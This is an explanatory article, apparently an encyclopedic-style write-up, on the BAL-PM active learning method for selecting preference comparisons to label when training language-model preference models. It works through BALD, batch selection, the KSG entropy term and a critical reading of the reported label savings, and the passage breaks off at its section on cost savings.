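# Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models: the BAL-PM method of Melo, Tigas, Abate and Gal

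## Why is it hard to choose which preferences people should label?

BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling) is a rule for choosing which pairs of language-model answers people should compare, so that a model of human preferences can learn from fewer comparisons. Melo, Tigas, Abate and Gal (2024), of the University of Oxford, proposed it in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

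A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a huge collection of writing. This training doesn't teach it which answers people find good, so developers usually add a stage in which people judge the model's output. A labeler reads a prompt (the text given to the model) and two completions (the model's answers) and marks the better one. This mark is called a preference label. A preference model trained on many such labels predicts which of two completions a person would prefer, and developers use its predictions to steer the language model across far more text than people could read.

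### From labels to a preference model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked with summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit. They took a language model that could already summarize and added a layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a post and a summary. Training then raises the reward of the summary that the labeler chose relative to the one that the labeler rejected. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

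P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the completions, and r is the reward. The left side is the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂, which equals y₁'s share of the total after both rewards are exponentiated. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 for y₁ gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training minimizes the average negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labelers' choices. The loss is 0.11 for a choice that the model gave a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 for one that it gave 0.1.

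Preference modeling takes a lot of labels. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimated that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take over four years of full-time work. Melo and colleagues, in their conference slides, put the price of 100,000 labels at anywhere from hundreds to millions of dollars and noted that labels in specialist fields such as medicine cost more. Hurrying labelers is risky. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries. Gleave and Irving recount that the resulting model copied the articles' opening sentences, apparently because labelers short of time had taken copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

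Labelers also disagree with one another. Melo and colleagues cite typical agreement of 60% to 75%, a range that Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had drawn from three earlier projects. Single figures scatter more widely:

- Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely and got 77% agreement between labelers and researchers, while the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.
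- Ziegler and colleagues found 38% agreement between authors and labelers on Reddit summaries, though their labelers chose among several texts, so chance agreement was lower too.
- *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% among human annotators on a sample of 300 items.
- *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that two experts differ on 50.1% of items in a dataset with a five-point scale, on which a difference of mere degree can count as disagreement.

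If every pair were equally contentious and labelers judged independently, agreement of 60% to 75% would mean that a single label matches the majority view about 72% to 85% of the time. Even at 75% agreement, roughly one label in seven would differ from the majority view.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a score that separates them

Active learning tries to choose the examples whose labels will improve the model most. The developer starts with a pool of unlabeled pairs. An acquisition policy picks some of them, people label those, the developer retrains the model, and the cycle repeats. The baseline is random sampling, which takes almost no compute and is often hard to beat.

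An obvious policy, called uncertainty sampling, is to pick the pairs for which the model's prediction is closest to 50%. Noisy labels make this less effective because a prediction can be near 50% for two reasons. The model may lack data (epistemic uncertainty), which more labels reduce, or the labels themselves may be noisy (aleatoric uncertainty). If two summaries are equally good, labelers will split about evenly no matter how many the developer asks, and uncertainty sampling will keep using labels on such pairs.

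Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, gave the name BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, to a score that targets the epistemic part. The underlying aim is older (Melo and colleagues credit a 1956 paper by the statistician D. V. Lindley): choose the item whose label should most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computed directly, this would require refitting the model for every candidate item and every possible label. Houlsby and colleagues avoided that by using a symmetry of information. What the label tells about the parameters equals what the parameters tell about the label, so one can work with the predictions alone:

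BALD = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The averages are over several versions of the model that all fit the labels collected so far. With neural networks, people commonly get these versions by training an ensemble, a handful of separate models. H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a two-way prediction. It is zero when the prediction is certain and peaks at 0.693 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms) when the prediction is 50%.

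| Predictions of two models | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.611 | 0.587 | 0.024 |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.683 | 0.005 |

In the top row, each model is confident but they contradict each other, so the pair scores about 0.37 nats. At least one model must be badly wrong, and a label will help to show which. When both models predict 0.5, the average prediction is just as uncertain, but the score is zero because the models agree that either response is equally likely to be preferred. The last two rows are an example from Truong's Stanford course slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, recomputed here in nats. Uncertainty sampling would choose the pair with predictions of 0.4 and 0.5, because their average is closer to 0.5, whereas BALD would choose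 the pair with 0.6 and 0.8, because the models differ more about it.

Houlsby and colleagues had already extended BALD to preferences between pairs of items, one query at a time, using a statistical model far smaller than a language model. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) object to BALD in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* because uncertainty about parameters can differ from uncertainty about predictions, and BALD doesn't account for which inputs the finished model will have to handle. A label may greatly reduce uncertainty about the parameters while barely improving the predictions people need.

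### Why a good score picks bad batches

Preference collection for language models doesn't fit BALD's assumption that the developer retrains the model after every label. Many labelers work in parallel and retraining is slow, so the developer has to choose a whole batch before knowing any of its labels. The simple approach is to score every item in the pool once and take the highest scorers.

Near-duplicates then get selected together, since almost identical items get almost identical scores. For example, suppose four models, A, B, C and D, are equally plausible. On one item, A and B predict 0.9 while C and D predict 0.1. On a different item, A and C predict 0.9 while B and D predict 0.1. Each item scores 0.37 nats, and labeling both yields the full 0.74 because the two labels separate the models in different ways. If the second item is instead a near-copy of the first, the BALD scores still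 add up to 0.74, but the two labels together provide only 0.51 nats because the second label mostly repeats the information in the first.

Preference data are prone to this problem because a pool often contains several pairs of completions for the same prompt. In Melo and colleagues' experiments, the first batch that BALD chose could include the same Reddit post ten or more times.

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) avoided the double counting in *BatchBALD*, which scores a batch by the information that all its labels jointly carry about the parameters. It builds the batch greedily, adding at each step the item that raises the joint score the most. The resulting batch is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible joint score. To show the problem with BALD, they tripled a standard set of handwritten digits and added slight noise to the images. With batches of ten, BALD did worse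 than random sampling on these data, while BatchBALD still performed well.

The drawback is the amount of computation. An exact joint score has to consider every combination of labels that the batch might receive, and with two possible labels per item, each extra item doubles the number of combinations. Ten items have 1,024, and a few hundred items have more than any computer could list. Sampling the combinations makes larger batches possible but makes the scores noisier. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, timed the selection on a pool of 10,000 items. BatchBALD took 566 seconds to pick 10 items and about 30,000 seconds, over eight hours, to pick 500. Taking the top BALD scores took 0.2 seconds. Their items had ten possible labels, so BatchBALD should be somewhat faster on preference data, but the difference between the two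 methods is very large.

Their own remedy was to add randomness. They observed that BALD scores go stale quickly: as the model learns from new labels the ranking changes, and on handwritten digits the items that had ranked in the top 1% had sunk towards the bottom after about 50 acquisitions. A current score is therefore only a rough guess at a later one, and it makes sense to draw the batch by lot, with better odds for higher scores. The three variants differ in how they set the odds:

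- **SoftmaxBALD** draws an item with probability proportional to exp(βs), where s is its BALD score.
- **PowerBALD** uses s^β, so an item with a score of zero never enters the batch.
- **SoftRankBALD** uses r^(−β), where r is the item's rank, and ignores the size of the scores.

The setting β controls how random the selection is. At zero, all three variants reduce to random sampling, and as β grows they approach the plain top-scorer rule. The choice of variant also matters. With β at 1, an item that scores 0.37 is ten times as likely to be picked next as one that scores 0.037 under PowerBALD, but only 1.4 times as likely under SoftmaxBALD.

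These methods are about as fast as plain BALD, and in the image experiments they performed nearly as well as BatchBALD. But they don't account for similarity between items. If a high-scoring item has ten copies, each copy is still likely to be selected, and only chance limits how many end up in the batch.

### The first attempt with language models

Gleave and Irving were the first to try active learning on preference labels for a fine-tuned language model. They had some reason for optimism, because in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues had used ensemble disagreement to choose comparisons in simulated robotics and Atari games, which reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the tasks.

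Gleave and Irving used the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, 92,858 of them for training. Their main model had 417 million parameters. To build an ensemble, they made several copies of the pretrained model, gave each a new random final layer, and fine-tuned each in full on a different random half of the data. To choose each of the 4,096 comparisons to label, they drew 16 at random and used an acquisition policy to pick one. They tried three policies. The first was uncertainty sampling. The second picked the comparison with the largest variance among the ensemble's predictions. The third, Thompson sampling, chose an ensemble member at random and picked the item to which that member gave the highest reward. Over five training runs, none of these policies produced significantly more accurate models than random sampling.

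Gleave and Irving then tested whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault. They trained an "oracle" model on all the human labels and used it to relabel the data, so they knew the true probability behind every label. If the ensemble's disagreement measured epistemic uncertainty well, it should have been largest where the ensemble's predictions differed most from the oracle's. The correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs fewer labels because it stays close to that model, but this also keeps the members from disagreeing. They cautioned that the result rests on a single task, summarization, where random sampling may be unusually strong.

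Melo and colleagues propose two causes for the failure. The first is bias in the uncertainty estimates, because deep networks allow only crude approximations to Bayesian inference, and these are especially poor for large language models. The oracle test directly supports this explanation. The second is choosing batches by scoring each item separately, which fills the batches with redundant items.

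The second explanation, redundancy, fits the 2022 experiment less well. Gleave and Irving made each pick from a fresh random draw of 16 comparisons and appear to have kept training the model as they picked, so near-duplicates were less likely to accumulate than in a batch of top scorers from the whole pool. They also did not test BALD itself, although Melo and colleagues call their BALD baseline equivalent to the earlier rule. The closest of the three policies, variance, can rank items differently from BALD. For example, predictions of 0.01 and 0.11 have the same variance as predictions of 0.45 and 0.55, but about five times the BALD score. So weak uncertainty estimates probably explain most of the 2022 result, while redundancy becomes the pressing problem when batches are large. BAL-PM mainly targets redundancy, by adding to the BALD score a term that favors unfamiliar prompts.

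## How does BAL-PM choose what to label?

BAL-PM gives every unlabeled pair in the pool a score with two parts. The BALD score is high when several versions of the preference model contradict each other about the pair. The entropy term is high when the pair's prompt lies far from the prompts already chosen. Melo and colleagues add the two:

score(x, y₁, y₂) = U(x, y₁, y₂) + β · e(x)

U is the BALD score, e(x) is the entropy term for the prompt x, and β sets how much the entropy term counts. They used β = 0.01. The procedure runs in this order:

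1. Run the language model once over every prompt and completion, and store the vectors it produces. Measure how far each prompt lies from its nearest neighbors.
2. Train an ensemble of adapters on the labels collected so far. (The experiments start with one batch of labeled pairs.)
3. Compute the BALD score of every pair in the pool.
4. For each prompt in the pool, count the chosen prompts nearby.
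5. Move the pair with the highest total score from the pool into the batch, and add one to the count of every prompt close to it.
6. Repeat step 5 until the batch is full. Then have people label the batch, add the labels to the training set and return to step 2.

The BALD scores stay fixed while a batch fills up. Only the neighbor counts change, so they alone keep near-duplicates out of the batch.

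### An ensemble on top of a frozen model

Gleave and Irving built their ensemble by fine-tuning whole copies of a fairly small language model. Most of the BAL-PM experiments use a 7-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuning several copies of it after every batch would take far more compute.

Melo and colleagues freeze the language model, so training never changes its parameters. They pass each prompt and completion through it and keep the vector from its last layer. A small network called an adapter, with a few million parameters, turns this vector into a reward. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies as usual. The ensemble consists of several adapters, each trained separately.

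In Bayesian terms, the ensemble approximates the range of parameter settings that are plausible given the labels with a few equally weighted points. Melo and colleagues reinitialize the adapters after every batch so that each round's choices depend less on chance effects from the previous round. They stop training when the adapters' predictions on a separate validation set no longer improve.

This makes the ensemble practical but probably doesn't improve its uncertainty estimates much. The adapters have even more in common than Gleave and Irving's fine-tuned copies did, since they all receive the same vectors. If the vectors for two summaries don't encode a factual error in one of them, none of the adapters can detect it, and they may all give the same wrong answer. Melo and colleagues accept that the BALD scores are biased, so they add a term that doesn't depend on preference labels.

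### The entropy term

For a prompt x, the term is

e(x) = log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d

- **D(x)** is twice the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbor among all prompts, labeled or not. Melo and colleagues set k to 13.
- **n(x)** is the number of already chosen prompts that lie within that neighbor's distance, D(x)/2, of x.
- **d** is, in theory, the number of dimensions of the feature space. In practice Melo and colleagues tuned it.
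- **ψ** is the digamma function, which behaves like the natural logarithm for large numbers. Its value at 1 is −0.577, and going from m to m + 1 adds 1/m, so ψ(2) is 0.423 and ψ(3) is 0.923.

The formula comes from estimating how densely points are packed. Here, the entropy of a set of points is high when they are spread out and low when they cluster. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the density. We can estimate the density around x by counting the points in a ball around it and dividing by the ball's volume. In d dimensions the volume grows as the radius to the power d, so minus the logarithm of the density is roughly d · log D(x) − log n(x), plus a constant. Dividing by d gives the entropy term, except that it uses ψ(n + 1) instead of log n. This corrects a bias in small counts and keeps the term finite when n is zero.

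A prompt therefore gets a high value if even its nearest neighbors are far away, or if it lies in a region from which BAL-PM has chosen few prompts so far.

Melo and colleagues simplify the entropy estimate, which averages over all prompts in the chosen set, by keeping only the new prompt's own contribution. This ignores that adding a prompt also raises the counts of chosen prompts close to it. They also drop a factor of d/N, where N is the number of prompts in the average. The factor does not affect rankings by entropy alone, but it matters once BALD is added, because it would shrink each new prompt's entropy contribution as the training set grew. BAL-PM instead keeps the weight on entropy fixed at β.

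### Why the distances cover the whole pool

The Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator is the standard way to estimate entropy from distances. It averages the logarithm of each point's distance to its k-th nearest neighbor in the same set. Applied to BAL-PM, it would use only the distances among the chosen prompts.

That works badly early on, when the chosen set is small. Suppose the pool holds fifty almost identical posts about a lost wallet, and BAL-PM has chosen none of them. With k = 3, each post looks novel because its third-nearest chosen neighbor is far away. This remains true after BAL-PM picks one or two of them, so three near-copies can enter the batch before the rest stop looking novel. Melo and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a cluster of identical points leads to duplicate picks, and say it happens because the estimator doesn't account for the unlabeled pool.

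They replaced it with the KSG estimator, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger introduced in *Estimating Mutual Information*. It sets the radius around each prompt using the pool and the chosen set together, then counts how many chosen prompts fall within that radius. The fifty wallet posts now have small radii from the start because they have one another as neighbors, and each pick immediately raises the counts of the posts nearest to it.

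This step is valid because the Kozachenko-Leonenko formula holds for any k, and k can differ from point to point. If n chosen prompts lie inside the radius, one can treat the radius as the distance to the (n + 1)th nearest chosen prompt and use ψ(n + 1) in place of ψ(k). Kraskov and colleagues developed this idea to measure how strongly two variables depend on each other. Their larger space combined both variables, whereas the larger set in BAL-PM contains more prompts.

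The result is a rough estimate of entropy. The prompt that fixes the radius is often unlabeled, so the radius only approximates the distance to a chosen prompt. The approximation is good only for large n, but in BAL-PM n usually can't exceed 13. The derivation also assumes that density is constant within each ball, which is doubtful for 13 neighbors in a space of thousands of dimensions. Kraskov and colleagues recommended a k of 2 to 4 for most purposes, since larger values increase the systematic error. These problems don't matter much if the term only has to rank prompts sensibly.

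Repeated prompts cause a more practical problem. Kraskov and colleagues warn that identical points make neighbor counts unreliable and suggest adding a tiny amount of noise to the data. If each pair in the pool counts as a separate point and a prompt has 14 or more pairs, its thirteenth neighbor is a copy of itself. D(x) is then zero, log D(x) is minus infinity, and BAL-PM can never choose the prompt. The published pseudocode has no step for this case, so anyone reimplementing the method must decide how to handle it.

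### A worked example

For example, a batch might have room for two of three candidate pairs. A1 and A2 share a prompt and have BALD scores of 0.060 and 0.058, while B has a distant prompt and a score of 0.052. Plain BALD picks A1 and A2 because they have the top two scores.

For BAL-PM, suppose β is 0.01, d is 1, and D is the same for both prompts. Then log D affects all three pairs equally and can be left out. BAL-PM has chosen nothing nearby yet, so every count is zero and every pair gains 0.01 × 0.577, or about 0.006.

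| Pair | BALD score | Total before the first pick (d = 1) | Total after A1 is in the batch (d = 1) | Total after A1 is in the batch (d = 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.060 | 0.0658 | – | – |
| A2 | 0.058 | 0.0638 | 0.0538 | 0.0580 |
| B | 0.052 | 0.0578 | 0.0578 | 0.0520 |

BAL-PM adds A1 to the batch because it has the highest total. A1 and A2 share a prompt, so this raises A2's count from zero to one and lowers A2's total by 0.01. B is too far from A1 for its count to change. B's total is now 0.004 higher than A2's, so BAL-PM picks B next.

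Each additional neighbor in the training set lowers a pair's overall score by less than the one before. With these settings, the first lowers it by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033, and 13 neighbors lower it by a total of 0.032. The preference for diversity is therefore limited. If one pair's BALD score is more than 0.032 higher than another's and their prompts are equally isolated, BAL-PM picks the higher-scoring pair however many of its neighbors are already in the training set.

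The effect of a pick is also local. Each prompt's radius reaches to its thirteenth neighbor, so adding one pair to the batch raises the counts of about 13 others on average. In a cluster of several hundred similar posts, most keep the same totals after the first pick. The log D term lowers the totals across the whole cluster, because it is low wherever the pool is crowded.

### Why d is 1 and not 4,096

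The 7-billion-parameter model represents a text with 4,096 numbers, so the theoretical value of d is 4,096. With that value, adding A1 lowers A2's score by only 0.01/4,096, or about 0.000002. A2 still scores higher than B, so BAL-PM makes the same choice as BALD. In this example, BAL-PM chooses B only if d is below about 1.7.

Melo and colleagues tried values of d from 4,096 down to 0.5, found that smaller ones often work better, and settled on 1. A likely reason can be derived from the formula, though it is not an experimental result. The distance D never changes during training, since it depends on the full set of prompts, labeled and unlabeled. Only the count n changes as BAL-PM chooses prompts, and the formula divides its effect by d, so a smaller d gives the count more influence. When d is 4,096, the entropy term is almost a fixed bonus for isolated prompts, which does little to stop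 BAL-PM from picking the same prompt repeatedly.

When the score is multiplied out, β is the weight on isolation, and β/d is the penalty for the first chosen neighbor. Changing d therefore changes the penalty without changing the weight on isolation. At d = 1 the two are equal, and a prompt with one chosen neighbor needs a D about 2.7 times as large to offset the penalty.

It is better to think of d as a tuning setting, and the best value for one language model or dataset may not suit another. Texts probably fill only a small part of the feature space, so their effective dimension is lower than 4,096. That could justify a value of d well below 4,096, but hardly 1, let alone 0.5, for material as varied as Reddit posts.

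### What the rule leaves out

The entropy term depends only on prompts, so all pairs that share a prompt get the same value and BALD alone decides among them. Once BAL-PM selects one of these pairs, it penalizes the others equally. This penalty can be too large or too small. For example, two pairs of summaries of the same post might differ in different ways, one mainly in length and the other in accuracy. Their labels would teach the model different things, but BAL-PM treats the second pair as partly redundant. Two pairs on unrelated posts might both set a long summary against a short one. Their labels could largely repeat each other, but BAL-PM applies no penalty.

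BatchBALD, the joint score of Kirsch and colleagues, can in principle distinguish these cases because it measures redundancy from the models' predictions. BAL-PM instead uses the distance between prompts as a substitute that takes less compute.

The entropy term also rewards an even spread over the feature space, rather than one that matches the prompts people usually write. Unusual prompts therefore get more than their share of labels, so Bickford Smith and colleagues' objection to BALD applies to BAL-PM too.

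BAL-PM takes the highest total at every pick, so once the adapters have finished training, the same pool always produces the same batch, apart from ties. Randomness enters earlier, for example through the adapters' starting values. Melo and colleagues call BAL-PM a "stochastic" policy, which can mislead because the word usually means that chance affects the selection, as in the weighted lotteries of *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* and the related *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021). The entropy in BAL-PM's formula measures how spread out the chosen prompts are, and a spread-out set doesn't require random selection.

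The difference matters when the BALD scores are poor. A random draw sometimes picks a pair that BALD has wrongly scored low. BAL-PM picks such a pair only if its prompt is unusual enough to offset the low score.

### Computing cost

The language model runs only before the first round. For the Reddit training set, it makes one pass over about 186,000 completions, plus the prompts. At four bytes per number, the completion vectors take up about 3 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary computer's memory. Comparing each pair's prompt with every other pair's would take about 4.3 billion distance calculations, but these also happen only once.

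Inside the loop, the developer trains small networks on stored vectors, and each pick requires little more than finding a maximum and updating some counts. Melo and colleagues ran each experiment in about a day on a single Nvidia A100 data-center processor. Because the language model only has to produce vectors, they could also use models of 70 and 140 billion parameters without fine-tuning them.

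### Dependence on the feature space

The main weakness Melo and colleagues name in their slides is that BAL-PM relies heavily on the quality of the language model's feature space. The entropy term treats distance between two prompts' vectors as a sign that labeling them would provide different information. If distance mostly reflects length or formatting, BAL-PM will spread the labels over lengths and formats instead of subjects.

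Melo and colleagues add a more specific worry, the "noisy TV" problem, which comes from research on agents that explore for themselves. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) describe it as a thought experiment in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. An agent gets a reward whenever it fails to predict what it will observe next, which normally leads it to unfamiliar places. If it comes across a television showing static, it can never predict the next image, so it keeps collecting rewards by watching. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the idea by adding a television to a virtual maze, with an action that changed the channel at random, and found that such randomness can be a problem for this kind of agent.

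For BAL-PM, the equivalent of static is a pool with many nonsense prompts, such as random characters or broken text. If these are scattered across the feature space, each one is far from everything else, and labeling one doesn't make the others look less novel. With β at 0.01, a prompt ten times as isolated as another gains 0.023 in score over it. A pair to which two models give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 has a BALD score of about the same size, so nonsense could displace pairs about which the models disagree.

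The BALD score only partly protects against nonsense prompts. If the adapters all predict about 50% for a nonsense pair, its BALD score is near zero and a useful pair can still outrank it. But the adapters have seen nothing like it in training, so their predictions may differ arbitrarily, which would raise the score. Burda and colleagues avoided the television problem by having their agent predict a quantity with no randomness in it. That solution doesn't carry over to BAL-PM, because the nonsense prompts really are unlike anything already labeled, even though their labels are of little use. A developer with a messy pool would have to filter out such prompts before selection.

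## How many labels did BAL-PM save, and how strong is the evidence?

BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random sampling to predict preferences between Reddit summaries equally well, and 68% fewer for summaries of news articles. BAL-PM chose labels only for Reddit posts, so the second figure shows how well Reddit labels prepare a model to predict preferences between news summaries. It does not show a saving in news labels, although Melo and colleagues present the two figures as savings on two datasets.

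### The experiment

Melo and colleagues used the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected for their 2020 paper instead of hiring labelers. They hid the labels, and whenever an acquisition policy picked a pair, they revealed its label and added the pair to the training set. All the policies choose from the same pairs and get the same human judgments, so the comparison between policies is fair.

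The pool held 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, or six to seven pairs per prompt on average. Each run collected 320 labels per round for 75 rounds, about 24,000 in all, or roughly a quarter of the pool. Melo and colleagues ran every policy with five random seeds.

After each round they measured the test log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the preference model gives to the labels in a test set. Higher is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores −0.693. Because labelers disagree, even a perfect model would score well below zero. If a single label matches the majority view 72% to 85% of the time, as typical agreement rates imply, the best possible score is between −0.59 and −0.42. An acquisition policy can therefore improve on the 50% model only within a fairly narrow range.

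One test set had 50,719 pairs of Reddit summaries. The other, an out-of-distribution test, had 2,284 pairs of summaries from CNN/DM, a collection of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles.

### The results

| Comparison | Reddit test | CNN/DM test |
|---|---|---|
| BAL-PM against random sampling | 33% fewer labels | 68% fewer labels |
| BALD against random sampling | No better | Better |
| BAL-PM with the KSG estimator against BAL-PM with the standard one | About 20% fewer labels | No gain |

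BALD's failure on Reddit matches Gleave and Irving's negative result. BAL-PM also outperformed the three randomized versions of BALD (SoftmaxBALD, PowerBALD and SoftRankBALD), which avoid near-duplicates only by chance.

As intended, nearly all the prompts in BAL-PM's batches were distinct, compared with only about 70% (roughly 224 out of 320) in a typical BALD batch. But random sampling rarely repeats prompts either. If every prompt had the same number of pairs, a random batch of 320 would contain about 317 distinct prompts. So variety within a batch is a better explanation for BAL-PM's advantage over BALD than for its advantage over random sampling. To beat random sampling, BAL-PM also has to pick pairs that improve the model more than the average pair does.

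A whole run collects 24,000 labels, but there are only 14,000 prompts, so at least 10,000 labels must go to prompts that already have one. BAL-PM mostly puts these repeats in different rounds, so the adapters have already learned from a prompt's first label when BALD scores that prompt's next pair.

Melo and colleagues also found that BAL-PM's final preference model, trained on a quarter of the labels, performed about as well as one trained on the full dataset. That is impressive, but it may partly be because the adapters can only use what the frozen language model's vectors contain, and so may stop improving long before they have trained on all the labels. In that case, a model trained on a random quarter of the pool would also perform nearly as well as one trained on the full dataset.

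### Which language models?

Most of the experiments used models with 7 billion parameters. With models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM needed 31% to 33% fewer labels than random sampling, so the method kept its advantage with much larger models, at least on this dataset.

The paper describes all its base models as "only unsupervised pre-trained", meaning they had learned to continue text but had no further training. However, its appendix names the 7-billion-parameter model as OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B. Teknium, who developed that model, describes it in *OpenHermes 2.5* as a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on a million examples, mostly from GPT-4. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with human feedback, so the smaller model could have indirectly learned something about what people like.

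Both policies used the same vectors, so this doesn't make the comparison with random sampling unfair. But the main experiments don't show how BAL-PM performs on a model with no instruction training, whose feature space may represent answer quality less clearly. The larger models provide some evidence on this, because the savings were almost the same and the appendix lists the models as Llama3-70b and Mixtral-8x22B, without the "instruct" label that usually marks a fine-tuned version.

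### Which parts of the method matter?

Melo and colleagues removed or replaced parts of BAL-PM to see what each one contributed. The full score did better than either of its two terms alone. BAL-PM without the entropy term is BALD, which did no better than random sampling on Reddit. Removing the BALD score instead leaves a method that spreads labels across the feature space but ignores what the model has yet to learn.

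Melo et al. also replaced the BALD score with total uncertainty, which includes label noise. This variant amounts to uncertainty sampling with an entropy term, and it did worse than BAL-PM. The entropy term can't correct for the label noise, because it doesn't distinguish pairs that labelers will disagree on from pairs that the model hasn't yet learned to predict.

On Reddit, a large part of the benefit came from the KSG estimator. BAL-PM needed about 20% fewer labels with KSG than with the standard estimator, which counts only the chosen prompts. If that 20% and the 33% saving over random sampling applied at the same level of performance, BAL-PM with the standard estimator would have saved only about 16% over random sampling, or about half as much.

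Melo and colleagues tested how sensitive the results are to β, the weight on the entropy term, by changing it 10-fold and 100-fold. With β ten times as large, 13 chosen neighbors lower a pair's score by 0.32, which nearly cancels the BALD score of a pair to which two models give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With β a hundred times as large, the entropy term would decide almost every pick. The entropy term can also be used without BALD, and Melo and colleagues tried adding it to other acquisition methods.

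### How large is a 33% saving?

With BAL-PM, a developer with a fixed quality target needs a third fewer labels, but one with a fixed labeling budget gets only a slightly better model, because preference models improve slowly as labels accumulate. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised accuracy by only about 1.1%. At that rate, going from 16,000 to 24,000 labels would raise accuracy by about 0.6%. This conversion is rough, since Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models, while Melo and colleagues trained adapters and measured log-likelihood.

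A flat learning curve also makes the percentage sensitive to small errors. A true accuracy gain of 0.4% would mean a 22% saving in labels, and a gain of 0.8% would mean a 40% saving. Melo and colleagues report standard errors over the five seeds, but they smoothed their curves, which makes it harder to say exactly where one policy reaches another's level. The evidence that BAL-PM beats random sampling on this dataset is therefore stronger than the evidence for a saving of 33%.

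The Reddit test is otherwise demanding, because random sampling produces a training set that resembles the pool, which is an advantage when the test data resemble the pool too. BAL-PM still did better than random sampling, even though it is designed to favor unusual prompts. However, the test set does not match the pool exactly. Stiennon and colleagues note that the later batches in their published data are mainly for evaluation, so the test pairs may include summaries by later models than the ones in the pool.

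### What the 68% means

The CNN/DM figure compares how many Reddit labels each policy needed to reach the same score on news summaries. BAL-PM needed about a third as many. This is useful to a developer who can't get labels for the kind of text the finished model will handle. It doesn't show how many labels BAL-PM would save a developer who wants to label news summaries, because the pool contained none.

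The gain may be larger on CNN/DM because BAL-PM favours unusual prompts, which probably helps when the test data are unlike most of the training data. About two thirds of the Reddit posts are about relationships, so a random sample is mostly relationship posts. BALD by itself also beat random sampling on CNN/DM, and the KSG estimator made no difference there. The disagreement between adapters may therefore explain much of the 68%, whereas on Reddit the entropy term was essential.

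The CNN/DM test is also less precise. It has only 2,284 comparisons, so the standard error in accuracy from sampling test items is about 1%, against 0.2% for the Reddit test. If accuracy on news also rose by 1.1% per doubling of labels, a 68% saving would mean an accuracy gain of about 1.8%. Testing both policies on the same items cancels some of the sampling error, but running more seeds doesn't remove it, because every seed uses the same test comparisons.

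News labels are noisy as well. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with each other on 66.9% of the news comparisons. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained only on Reddit labels, agreed with labelers on 66.5%. A preference model can thus nearly match a single labeler without any news labels, and the test mostly measures how quickly it does so.

### The labels outside the count

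Melo and colleagues used another 33,083 labeled Reddit pairs as a validation set to decide when to stop training the adapters in each round and to choose BAL-PM's settings. The data platform Baselight lists 86,086 validation comparisons in the published dataset, which equals the combined size of the validation set and the two test sets. These labels already existed, so using them added no labeling cost.

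A new project would also have to obtain validation labels. The validation set here has 33,083 labels, more than the 24,000 that a full run acquires. Suppose random sampling needs 24,000 training labels and BAL-PM needs 16,000. Adding the validation labels to both brings the totals to about 57,000 and 49,000, and the saving falls from 33% to 14%.

That calculation is pessimistic, because a developer could manage with far fewer validation labels. With 1,000, the saving would still be about 32%. But the experiments don't show how well BAL-PM works with a small validation set. Early stopping matters most in the first rounds, when the adapters have only a few hundred training labels and could easily overfit. A developer who had 33,083 labeled pairs could also train on most of them, which would add more training labels than the whole selection procedure does.

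BAL-PM has settings that random sampling does not, and choosing them is harder to do cheaply. To try a new value of β, a developer has to rerun the selection, which will pick some different pairs. Melo and colleagues could look up the labels for those pairs, but a developer with an unlabeled pool would have to pay for them or use the published settings and hope they suit the new data.

### The savings in money

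Melo and colleagues estimate that BAL-PM would save "hundreds of thousands of dollars" and months of labeling work at the current scale of language models. They give no calculation, but readers can check whether the estimate is reasonable.

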